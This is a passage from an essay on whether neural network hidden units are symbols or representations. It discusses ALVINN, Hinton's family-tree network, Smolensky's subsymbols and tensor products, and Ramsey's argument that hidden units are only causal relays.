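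Touretzky had set out a narrower idea of symbols shortly before. Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, defines symbols as the things whose composition produces systematic, combinatorial representations. One of the examples is a network by Terry Regier that learned spatial prepositions such as "above" and "into" from cartoon images. Touretzky praised the work but saw no symbols in it. It contained trained detectors, which output 1 when a certain relation holds in the image, and Touretzky called these sensory predicates. Applied to ALVINN, this view yields the following argument:

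1. Symbols are things that combine systematically into larger representations.
2. A unit that merely detects something in an image does not do this.
3. ALVINN's hidden units are detectors of this kind at most, and the network has no process that combines them into larger representations.
4. ALVINN's hidden units are therefore not symbols.
5. A definition of "symbol" that is broad enough to include them also includes the metal strip in a thermostat, so the hypothesis that intelligence requires symbols would rule out very little.

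The first two steps come from Touretzky's paper, which doesn't mention ALVINN. The last step is a natural way to spell out the complaint about the tent.

ALVINN combines its left-edge and right-edge detectors to determine a steering direction, which one could raise as an objection to the third step. But it combines them by adding their weighted activations, and a sum doesn't preserve how its parts were arranged. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same parts but different meanings, so a system that represents both must be able to put "dog" in either role. ALVINN's weights give its left-edge unit only one role.

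*Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks* (Touretzky and Derthick, 1987) lists mobility as one of five properties of ideal symbol structures. In the programming language Lisp, symbols are mobile because a program can easily copy their addresses and pass them on. If a network identifies a symbol with activity in a particular unit, the symbol cannot be moved to another unit. In ALVINN, copying the left-edge unit's activation into another hidden unit would not transfer the activation's meaning, because the other unit has different outgoing weights.

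Neural networks may still have symbols. Touretzky and Derthick describe a network, BoltzCONS, whose symbols are mobile. In 1993 Touretzky also suggested that a symbol in a network could be a cluster of similar activity patterns that vary somewhat with context. The objection is to calling ALVINN's hidden units symbols, and to the idea that any definition of a symbol is acceptable.

The fifth step is less secure. Vera and Simon used "symbol" broadly. They thought that DNA represents information symbolically, and they called Rodney Brooks's simple mobile robots very good examples of orthodox symbol systems. The hypothesis can still have content under a broad definition of a symbol if the conditions for being a whole symbol system remain strict. But ALVINN would not meet those strict conditions, and without them its success would do little to support the hypothesis that Newell and Simon had proposed.

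### How much of the dispute was about a word

Much of the disagreement was about what "symbol" means. Both arguments are compatible with everything Pomerleau reported about the weights. People who use the word for any internal pattern that stands for something and guides behaviour can say that ALVINN has symbols, while people who reserve it for parts that combine can say that it has none. Both would expect the van to drive the same way.

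The people who built the Navlab already used the narrower sense. Vera and Simon quote a passage in which Pomerleau and two colleagues contrast reactive tasks such as following a road, which the networks do well, with the "symbolic tasks" that a complete journey also requires. The networks could not determine that the vehicle should turn left to reach a destination, or that a different network should take over after it turned from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road. The Navlab used a map for both purposes.

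These are facts about what the system can do, so the disagreement here is about more than words. If the hidden units were symbols in Touretzky's sense, we would expect the system to be able to use their content for new purposes, such as following the instruction "take the second road on the left". The failure at junctions is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the network never received the destination as an input. Even a perfect symbol processor could not have determined which way to turn without it.

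A problem that Pomerleau noticed in 1988 is more telling. At a fork in the road, the network could favour two very different directions at once, one for each branch, and often switched back and forth between them. Sticking to either branch would have solved the problem without a destination, but it requires something that stands for the choice and lasts from one image to the next, which ALVINN lacked. A memory for one choice is far less than a full symbol system, so the example supports only one of Newell and Simon's conditions.

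ALVINN can't settle whether intelligence in general requires symbols that combine. It followed roads without such symbols, but its limits show that road following is only part of driving.

### "The road is on the left" or "steer left"?

A hidden unit might describe the road, command a turn or do both, whether or not it is a symbol. Pomerleau wrote that a unit is stimulated by a road on the left and suggests a left turn. This looks like what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, which describes and directs at once. Vera and Simon came close to the same idea with the English word "wash", which names both dirty laundry and what to do with it. They treat the two uses as sides of the same function but assign a separate symbol to each, whereas a hidden unit in ALVINN has only one activation for both.

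The two readings are hard to separate on roads of a fixed width, but the sensitivity analysis provides one clue. The unit that mainly supported left turns was active when the road was on the left, but also when the road was closer to the middle and headed left. Pomerleau points out that a centred road heading left and a road on the left heading straight require the same steering. The unit thus tended to group images that look different but require the same action. "A left turn is needed" fits this better than "the road is on the left". The first reading is still partly a description, since it can be true or false of the van's situation, but it groups situations by the action they require.

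Other units are easier to classify as either describing the road or giving a command. The left-edge detector responds to a fairly specific feature of the image and supports many steering directions, so "the left edge of the road is here" summarizes it better than any command. The units that suppress wrong directions are more like commands. One of them responds to a wide range of roads, and its contribution becomes clear only from the outputs it suppresses. Its content, if it has any, is something like "don't steer that way".

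The choice of reading affects whether a unit counts as mistaken. Suppose a hidden unit in that network responded to the ditch and pushed the steering in the direction that kept the van on the road. On the way back, the ditch was on the other side. If the unit's activation meant "the ditch is here", it was still correct, and the mistake was using the ditch as a guide. If it meant "a turn this way is needed", it was now false. Training favours the second reading, because it only ever corrected the steering. The first reading is more useful to an engineer, because it explains why the van swerved and what to change in the training data.

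A second use for the same activations would strengthen the case for calling them a description. Baluja and Pomerleau (1995), in *Using the Representation in a Neural Network’s Hidden Layer*, proposed using them to focus attention for a particular task. A process that decides where to look does not need a steering command, but it can use information about where the road is. The activations could stay the same while gaining this new use, like the thermostat strip when a pointer and a scale are added.

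The unit that responds to two roads fits neither reading well on its own. As a command, it would be "steer slightly left or slightly right", and as a description, "the road is a little to one side". Neither specifies a direction. The van can steer correctly only because the other hidden units have different activations in the two cases, and the output units add up the input from all the hidden units.

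## Microfeatures and distributed patterns: reading many units together

ALVINN's two-road unit can be interpreted only together with the other hidden units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) had already described networks that represent everything this way. In a distributed representation, an item is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items, whereas a local representation gives each item its own unit. The individual units in a distributed representation may stand for microfeatures, fine-grained properties that different items can share.

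Overlapping patterns affect what a network learns. Suppose it learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas have one unit each, changing the weights from the chimpanzee unit leaves the gorilla unit's weights unchanged. If their patterns overlap, the weights from the shared units change too, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training reverses the change for the units common to all apes but keeps it for the units that distinguish chimpanzees. If the patterns were chosen at random, the overlaps would only make unrelated facts interfere with each other.

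Course slides from the University of Toronto define distributed representation as a many-to-many relationship between two sets of things, such as concepts and neurons. Whether a unit is local therefore depends on which concepts we compare it with. H1 in the holiday network responds to all five properties of a holiday, so it isn't a local representation of any one of them, but it is a local representation of the longer label that fits it exactly.

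The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that spreading an item over many units was too weak a condition for distributed representation. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that a mental image may also extend over many neurons, yet mental images are a standard example from the older, symbolic tradition. Van Gelder's stricter condition is superposition, which requires the same units or weights to carry several contents at once. His doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation*, describes a single point in the space of representations that stands for many contents at once. The holiday network meets the condition in its weights, because the same 15 numbers store what it has learned about every holiday. Superposition comes in degrees, and LibreTexts points out that some symbolic models also reuse one feature in many concepts. Interpretability researchers now use the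 word more narrowly, for storing more features than there are units. Transformer Circuits Thread treats superposition and composition as two ideas within distributed representation.

### A network that learned two family trees

In early demonstrations of distributed representation, the experimenter usually chose the patterns. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, wanted a network to learn them. The task was to complete statements about two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with 12 members and the same structure. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", for example, the network should turn on the output units for Margaret and Jennifer. The two family trees yield 104 examples, using 12 relationships such as father, wife and nephew.

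Each person has one input unit and one output unit, so the input contains no information that Colin has more in common with his sister than with his grandfather. The 24 input units for people feed a group of six hidden units, and the 12 input units for relationships feed another six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then the output. The six hidden units for people are too few for each of the 24 people to have a separate unit.

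Hinton trained the network on 100 of the examples, in 1,500 sweeps. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so that unit's six outgoing weights largely determine the person's pattern. Hinton could therefore read the patterns off the weights. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so Colin's pattern was very similar to Alfonso's, who has the same place in the Italian tree. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person came from.

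None of the six units for the first person tracked that person's sex. Hinton attributed this to the relationship words, which already determine the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always female, whoever's aunt she is. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. Hinton thought that adding a neutral word such as "spouse" would have pushed the network toward encoding the first person's sex too. So what the units learn to track depends on the questions in the training set as well as on the families.

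Hinton tested the network on the four remaining examples. He trained it twice, from different random weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only that the network generalised correctly to all four. Eight test answers are not much evidence, but in every test case that Hinton displayed, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, which also suggests that it used what the trees had in common.

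The neat division of labour among the units is partly due to how Hinton trained the network. To make the weights easier to read, the program shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that only useful weights stayed large. This in effect penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Hinton noted that it sometimes caused two units to develop similar weights, each half the size that a single unit would need, because two weights of w/2 incur only half the penalty of one weight of w. So the penalty, rather than anything about the families, can lead two units to represent the same content.

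Hinton was also careful about the word "means". One can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that its activity means that a person is old. Each unit then divides the 24 people into two sets, and a good division helps to express the regularities in the family trees. This avoids what Hinton called awkward questions about whether the network understands what "old" means. But the members of the oldest generation are exactly the people with grandchildren in the tree, so a list of names can't show whether a unit stands for being in the oldest generation or for being a grandparent.

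### Smolensky's subsymbols

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, developed these ideas into a general hypothesis about intuitive thought, thought that doesn't consist of consciously following rules. Under this hypothesis, a concept such as coffee corresponds to a complex pattern over many units, and the units correspond to features finer than the concepts people use to describe a task. In the past-tense network, for example, an input unit can stand for "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky called the activity of a single unit a subsymbol.

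Smolensky argued that the meanings of a network's units must be complicated because the units perform only very simple operations. A symbolic program can use symbols with simple meanings, much like those of words, because it gets its power from complicated operations on them.

Exact laws therefore exist only for units, much as Derthick and Plaut had suggested, and any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. Smolensky distinguished this from the view that networks merely implement symbolic programs, as Touretzky and Hinton's production system does. If they did, the symbolic description would be exact too. He admitted, however, that there was no systematic way to find out which features a given network's units stand for.

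Smolensky's best-known example shows what an approximate symbol might look like. Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of neural networks, had suggested in a 1984 debate that one could find a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting that of a cup without coffee. Smolensky did this with a made-up set of features:

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Remainder |
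|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The remainder represents only coffee in a cup, since the curved sides come from the cup's shape and the porcelain is part of the cup. Smolensky pointed out that one could just as well start with a can, a tree or a man. For a can of ground coffee, the remainder might be brown powder, powder touching metal, and a burnt odour. Of these, only the odour also appears in the table. The network would have a family of similar patterns for coffee rather than a single one, and their similarity would explain why it treats them alike. Smolensky wrote that the context of a symbol in this kind of network is "manifest inside it",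 whereas in a symbolic program the context consists of the other symbols around it.

The meaning of the larger pattern depends on context, but the meanings of the units don't. The unit for a burnt odour stands for the same thing whether the coffee is in a cup or a can. Smolensky stipulated these meanings, and conceded that the features in the example were not really fine enough to be subconceptual. The example therefore can't show that the hidden units of a trained network have stable, fine-grained contents.

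### Units whose activations fall into bands

In *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, the philosopher Berkeley looked for subsymbols in a network that had learned its own hidden units. Berkeley had analysed this network in 1995 with the psychologist Michael Dawson and three other colleagues. The network received simple arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", and had to identify each argument's type and whether it was valid. It had 14 inputs, ten hidden units and three outputs, and was trained on 576 arguments.

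The network consisted of value units, which Dawson and Schopflocher had described in 1992. Unlike a sigmoid unit, a value unit has a bell-shaped activation function, so its activation is high only when its total input is close to one value.

After training, the researchers froze the weights, ran all 576 arguments through the network again, and plotted the activations of each hidden unit. The activations of value units often form separate bands. The researchers then looked for "definite features" of each band. A definite feature is either an input with the same value for every argument in the band, or a pair of inputs that always agree or always differ within the band.

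Hidden unit 8's activations fell into three bands of 192 arguments each. The mean activation was 0.03 when the first premise contained "or", 0.11 when it contained "if … then", and 0.82 when it contained "not both … and". Berkeley called the unit a connective detector. Someone who looked only at what made it strongly active would have labelled it "not both … and" and missed the other two bands. But the bands alone don't establish that later units use the small difference between 0.03 and 0.11. Detecting the connective was also easy, because two of the input units already encoded it.

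Most of the other hidden units were harder to label. Unit 3 stayed close to 0 for 456 arguments that had no definite features in common. Its activation was about 0.99 for 86 arguments in which the first letter of the first premise matched the conclusion and the second letter matched the second premise. It was about 0.81 for another 12 arguments that had the same two matches, plus "or" as their connective and a particular arrangement of negations. So a somewhat lower activation went with more specific content, which makes it awkward to read a unit's activation as the degree to which one feature is present.

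All valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten hidden units. The definite features of these bands matched the textbook rule, except that they did not require the conclusion and the second part of the premise to be both negated or both not negated. Berkeley attributed this omission to the limited training set, which did not make the check necessary.

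Berkeley concluded that a subsymbol is the activation of an individual hidden unit. Unit 8's activations designate connectives, so they also count as symbols in Vera and Simon's broad sense, but they can't combine in the way Touretzky and Pomerleau required of symbols. Berkeley thought that, on the broad definition, symbols and subsymbols might differ less than people had supposed, and that there was a prima facie case that neural networks are symbolic systems.

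That goes further than the evidence. Unit 8 picks out nothing finer than the concepts of the task. A logic textbook would mention "or" and "if … then", so the unit fits Smolensky's definition of a subsymbol but counts against the hypothesis that units are subconceptual. The researchers also designed their method for value units, so the result may not carry over to sigmoid units.

In a 2005 study that LibreTexts describes, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem and then removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's function appeared to be, the more severe and specific the errors its removal caused. Some hidden units therefore have functions of their own, even in a network that learned without any labels.

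### Constituents that keep their meaning

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published what became the standard objection to neural networks as models of thought. People who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog", a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. A symbolic theory explains it easily, because the same symbols recur in both sentences with the same meanings. They argued that if a network has no such recurring constituents, nothing explains why the two abilities go together, and that if it does have them, it is merely one way of implementing a symbol system.

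In their view, microfeatures don't help with this. The concept of a dog may involve having fur, but having fur isn't part of the representation "dog" in the way that "dog" is part of "the dog chased the cat".

In the family-tree network, Colin is a pattern over six units near the input when he is the person in the question, and a pattern over six different units near the output when he is the answer. Nothing in the design makes the two patterns alike. Hinton asked how one could know that John in "John hit Mary" has anything to do with John in "Mary divorced John". His solution was to add a standard pattern for each person and a mechanism that translates between it and the patterns for particular roles, but the family-tree network included neither.

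Smolensky replied that the objection applied only to networks with one unit per item, since distributed patterns do have constituents, such as the pattern for coffee within the pattern for a cup of coffee. This answer is incomplete, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for constituents that stay the same from one context to another. If the patterns for a dog that chases and a dog that is chased only resemble each other, it remains unclear why a network that can represent one can also represent the other.

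Smolensky's more exact reply was the tensor product representation, which McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. A structure consists of fillers, such as "dog" and "cat", and roles, such as chaser and chased. Each filler and each role is a vector, a list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. One then adds up the results for all the filler-role pairs.

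For a small example that omits the verb, let dog = (1, 2), cat = (3, 1), chaser = (1, 1) and chased = (1, −1). Binding two numbers to two numbers gives four products, so the whole structure needs four units.

| Unit | Dog as chaser | Cat as chased | Sum: the dog chased the cat | Sum: the cat chased the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × (−1) = −3 | −2 | 2 |
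| C | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 | −1 |

The two sums differ here, whereas adding only the two animals' vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences. The chaser's vector is ((A + B)/2, (C + D)/2), which is (1, 2), the dog, for the first sentence and (3, 1), the cat, for the second. Subtracting instead of adding gives the animal that was chased. The recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

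The dog contributes the same vector, (1, 2), in both sentences, so its meaning no longer depends on context. But no unit stands for the dog or for the chaser. Unit A's value of 4 in both sentences is the sum of contributions from the dog and the cat, which is superposition in van Gelder's sense.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the context-dependent constituents of the coffee example can't explain systematicity. They thought tensor products fail for a different reason. When a symbolic system represents a sentence, the symbol for the dog is physically present. The network's only activations are the four sums, which don't include the vector (1, 2). Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something absent can't cause anything. They added that showing someone could build a systematic network isn't enough, because a theory has to explain why minds are always systematic.

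The point about causes is weaker than it sounds. A later unit can calculate (A + B)/2 with two weights of 0.5, so its activation will depend on which animal is the chaser, even though no single earlier unit holds that number. The demand for an explanation is harder to meet, because networks in general don't have to use tensor products.

### Do trained networks learn tensor products?

Smolensky proposed a way to design a network. Nearly 40 years later, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks develop the same structure through training.

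They began with small networks that had to copy a list of one to six letters, reverse it, or take letters alternately from its two ends. Each network had an encoder, which turns the list into a vector or several vectors, and a decoder, which produces the answer from them. The researchers then trained a second model to imitate the encoder's vectors, but allowed it to use only this formula:

vector = W(filler 1 ⊗ role 1 + filler 2 ⊗ role 2 + …) + b

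⊗ stands for the binding operation, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Training finds W, b and the vectors for the fillers and roles. To test the imitation, the researchers gave it to the original decoder and counted how often the decoder still produced the whole correct answer.

The researchers had to specify the roles in advance. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the imitation's average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. The networks included plain feedforward networks, recurrent networks, which read the list one letter at a time, and transformers. Accuracy was poor when every letter had the same role, so that the formula recorded which letters were present but not their order. The exception was a separate set of networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task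 in which the original order doesn't matter.

A scheme in which each letter's role depended on its two neighbours did worse, even though it offered 729 roles instead of 21. This suggests that the method detects something about the networks and doesn't succeed with just any formula that has enough adjustable numbers.

The researchers then studied seven large language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and GPT-2. They examined the vector that each model produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder could reconstruct every sentence from the imitation.

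The language models themselves had not used the imitated full stops, so the researchers then studied one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, more closely. They gave it six kinds of task in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input with imitations and let the model continue from there. Even on the task with the largest gap, its accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on average. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list called x".

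In further experiments, they changed only part of a representation. When the model received −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. They also moved adjectives, editing the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that the model responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. These results bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's point about causes, since changing one constituent inside the sum changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

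The networks might still have had a separate, unrelated code for each pair, such as one for "dog as subject" and another for "dog as object". To test for this, the researchers kept certain pairs out of the imitation's training. For example, it might be trained only on lists without the letter C in third place, and then have to represent a list with C there. It can do this only if the network's code for C in third place is related to its codes for C elsewhere and for other letters in third place. With several new pairs at once, the imitations did better than chance for every network except a transformer on the alternating task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

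This is good evidence that constituents can recur with the same content in trained networks, but a high score for an imitation can overstate how cleanly a network stores them. The imitation is built from the words and from roles the researchers assigned, so it can restore detail that is blurred in the network's own vector. The decoder was trained on GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors, yet on sentences with more varied grammar it reconstructed 71% from those vectors and 96% from the imitations. McCoy and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model realises a symbolic structure only approximately, much as Smolensky proposed in 1988. The method also can't distinguish tensor products from several related ways of binding, which are special cases of the same formula, and it doesn't explain how a network produces such vectors.

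The results also do not fully meet the demand to explain why thought is always systematic. As McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, networks often handle new combinations badly. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop well-structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training. If so, the constituents of those representations keep their meaning across familiar combinations but might not keep it in new ones.

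The recurring contents in these experiments also correspond to patterns across many units. An edit that replaces 3 with 8 changes every number in the relevant vectors, each by a specific amount. McCoy and colleagues use pairs of letters to illustrate the difference between reading single units and reading patterns. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, a network could encode "CA" as (3, 1), with one unit for each position, which anyone could read. After W rotates and stretches these vectors, each unit's activation depends on both letters, and neither unit has an obvious label. This makes the units much harder for a person to read, but it need not make any difference to the network, because the next layer can undo the transformation with suitable weights.

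## The argument that hidden units represent nothing and only do work

If a later layer can use patterns that no person can label, the labels may matter only to people. The numbers in a hidden layer would then help turn input into output without representing anything. The philosopher William Ramsey defended a general version of this view in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, which argues that most of the things cognitive scientists call representations do not represent anything.

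Machine learning researchers often use "representation" for any intermediate pattern of activation, and in that sense the view that hidden units represent nothing is plainly false. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, prefer the narrower philosophical sense, in which a representation is an internal component that has the function of carrying information about things outside the system and thereby producing suitable behaviour. Ramsey's doubts concern roughly this narrower sense.

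### What a representation has to do

Ramsey asks what job a state must do to count as a representation, and calls this the job description challenge. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, sets out the argument in detail. For hidden units, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is a representation only if it functions as one. It must have a content, it must affect other states, and the content must help to explain how the system works.
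2. The usual reason for saying that a hidden unit represents something is that it responds reliably to some condition, and perhaps that training gave it its place in the network because of this.
3. A reliable response, even with such a history, gives the content nothing to explain.
4. Hidden units only respond and relay. Once we know what makes a unit active and which weights pass its activation on, we know its whole contribution.
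5. Hidden units are therefore causal relays, not representations.

Ramsey supports the third step with the example of a gun's firing pin. The pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and gunmakers put it there for that reason. It therefore meets the philosopher Fred Dretske's conditions for representation, which require that a thing respond reliably and that it was recruited because it does. But nobody thinks the pin represents that someone pulled the trigger. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* mentions another of Ramsey's cases, rusting iron, which would have to represent the presence of water and oxygen.

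The argument fits ALVINN, the steering network, rather well. We can say that one of its hidden units means "the left edge of the road is here", or that the unit becomes active when certain pixels are bright and others dark, and then raises certain steering outputs. The second description predicts every movement of the steering wheel without mentioning a road. Calling the unit a command instead of a description doesn't obviously help. Ward puts the same challenge to states that direct behaviour, and a unit that can only raise or lower particular outputs would fail it.

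Ramsey does accept some representations. People give a system's inputs and outputs their meaning, and a classical program also breaks its task into smaller computations with their own inputs and outputs. A program that multiplies 4 by 3 through repeated addition passes through 4 and 8 before reaching 12. To explain why this works, we have to treat the intermediate states as standing for 4 and 8. Ramsey also accepts internal models, such as a map that a system consults in place of the terrain.

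The first exception may apply to some hidden units. In Poole and Mackworth's hand-built network for "if x then y else z", one hidden unit calculates "x and y", a smaller problem whose answer is used to solve the larger one. That unit seems to represent something by Ramsey's own standard. Poole and Mackworth's trained network had only a rough match for it, so whether a given hidden unit qualifies depends on how cleanly training happened to divide the task, and no general argument can settle that in advance.

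### Content in the weights

A defender of representation could look for it in the weights instead of the activations, since the weights hold what a network has learned. *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a blog post on the book, lists this among the four notions of representation that Ramsey examines, and calls it tacit representation, without vehicles. The weights together are supposed to hold all the facts, though no single weight stands for any one of them.

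Ramsey thinks this describes a disposition, not a representation. The weights make the network respond in certain ways, as the structure of any machine does. In a coin-sorting machine, for example, each coin rolls until it falls through the first slot wide enough for it. The widths of the slots explain why the machine sorts correctly. Saying that the machine tacitly represents the sizes of the coins would add nothing to what we already know about the slots.

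*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) laid the groundwork for this argument. It describes a small network, Network A, trained to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). The network had 16 input units (eight for the animal and eight for the feature attributed to it), four hidden units and one output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

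They then trained Network B in the same way on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, the extra fact would be a separate item that one could point to and delete. The two networks instead differed in many weights, and none of the differences corresponded to the new fact. Ramsey and his co-authors also could not find a part of either network that stored "Dogs have fur". Every answer depended on many weights and hidden units, each of which contributed to many answers.

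They compared this with the common-sense view of beliefs. On that view, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have used both, so Clouseau could conclude from either belief that he is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which belief Clouseau reasoned from. Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for the assumptions that beliefs are separate states, that they have contents, and that each can be active in one inference and idle in another.

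Nothing in Network A seems to fit the ordinary idea of a belief. Its response to "Dogs have fur" is a pattern over the four hidden units, but the pattern exists only while the network is processing that statement, whereas people keep their beliefs when asleep. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights underlie all its dispositions, so it makes no sense to say that one was active and another inactive. The paper concludes that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The three philosophers took no position on whether human memory does work like this.

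The 1990 argument is narrower than Ramsey's later one. According to it, both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but neither stores it in a separate part. The conclusion that the weights represent nothing also requires Ramsey's later premise that something without a part of its own can't do the job of a representation.

### Could the separate parts be there after all?

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code might exist, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought critics had to show that such a code was likely.

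The input codes they printed would allow a separate part of the network to store the new fact in their own example. All 16 of the original statements have 0 at the ninth and tenth inputs, and "Fish have eggs" has 1 at both. So one could take Network A and change only the eight weights leading from those two inputs, until the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have scales". The other 16 answers would not change, and restoring the eight weights would delete the new fact. This is a crude way to store a belief, since the same weights would also affect the answer to "Dogs have eggs", and it works only because the code happened to have unused inputs. But it shows that, for this fact at least, the widespread differences came from retraining the whole network, and its design did not require them.

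Forster and Saidel (1994) offered their own counterexample in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. Egan (1995) describes it in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network. The obvious reply is that a representation that can be added or deleted separately isn't truly distributed. But if that is true by definition, the 1990 argument is safe only because the definition rules out every counterexample, and the argument no longer shows which real networks it covers.

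Egan's own objection, which doesn't depend on a hidden code, targets the step from "no separate part represents this fact" to "the representation of this fact causes nothing". Biologists say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, and the gene has a distinct role in how the body develops. Yet the chemical structures that make up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry. A belief could likewise be a distinct cause in psychology without being a distinct part of a network. But then we could no longer expect to find the belief by examining units and weights, so this defence of beliefs gives little support to the idea that a hidden unit has a meaning.

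Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it, a test that doesn't require finding the part of the network that holds the belief. Stich objected in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train. If he had not known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly rule out the train belief as the cause.

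The holiday network contains a case much like this. For a holiday that offers only heat, H1 is 0.98 and H2 is 0.69, and they add −8.4 and −6.1 to the output unit's total. The output is practically 0, which means the network predicts that the person will dislike the holiday. The output would be 0.15 with only H1 switched off and 0.02 with only H2 switched off, so the prediction would be "dislikes" either way. By Clark's test, then, neither unit made a difference, although both lowered the output. So there can be a definite answer about which internal states contributed to an output, even when the test fails to identify them. Network A has such sums too, but there is no agreed way to match their terms to facts about dogs and fish.

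Stich also came to doubt the larger conclusion that there are no beliefs. People can be badly mistaken about things that exist, so there could be beliefs even if the common-sense view of them is wrong in many ways. Stich thought there was probably no fact about how wrong a theory has to be for the things it describes not to exist. The same doubt applies to Ramsey's job description. A hidden unit that does only part of the job might be a poor representation or not a representation at all, and it isn't obvious how to decide which.

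### Explaining success instead of movement

Several philosophers agree that content has to explain something, but think the relay story leaves it something to explain. Nicholas Shea has developed this answer in the most detail. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) quotes the method Shea proposed in 2013. Shea starts with something a system does in its environment, looks at an explanation of it that mentions representations, asks why that explanation succeeds, and works out what the contents would have to be for it to succeed.

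In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea argues that content depends on exploitable relations between a system's internal states and the world. A state may correlate with some condition, or relations among several states may match relations among things outside the system. The relation that fixes the content is the one that explains how the system performs its task, where the task is an outcome that evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised.

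In ALVINN, the pixels and weights explain why the wheel turned two degrees to the left. To explain why that turn kept the van on the road, we also need to know that the unit's activation varies with the position of the road's actual edge, on wide and narrow roads, in sun and shade. On Shea's account, this is why the unit represents the edge and not merely a pattern of bright pixels.

Ramsey could reply that the correlation explains all of this and that "content" is just another word for it. Shea would agree that the correlation is the explanation, but would say that content consists in a correlation that explains success in this way. The two then disagree about whether content has to add something to the correlation, and the firing pin example was supposed to show that it does. Shea can answer that example too, because the account requires an outcome that the system reaches under varied conditions.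 That requirement rules out the discharge of a gun but not ALVINN's steering, although a thermostat is harder to rule out.

The account has another drawback. Because the task depends on history, an exact copy of ALVINN that formed by chance would at first represent nothing, though it would steer just as well. Anyone who wants to determine what a network represents from its weights alone will find this hard to accept.

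Sprevak reaches a similar position by separating what makes something a representation from what it is about, two questions that Ramsey conflates. A reliable response may not be enough to make something a representation, but it could still determine what a representation is about. Its wider use would make it a representation, as when later processing uses a detector for edges or faces as a stand-in for the edge or face. On this view, such units do more than relay signals. But someone then has to show that the later processing exists, and in ALVINN it consists of one weighted sum.

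### Resemblance between activation patterns and the world

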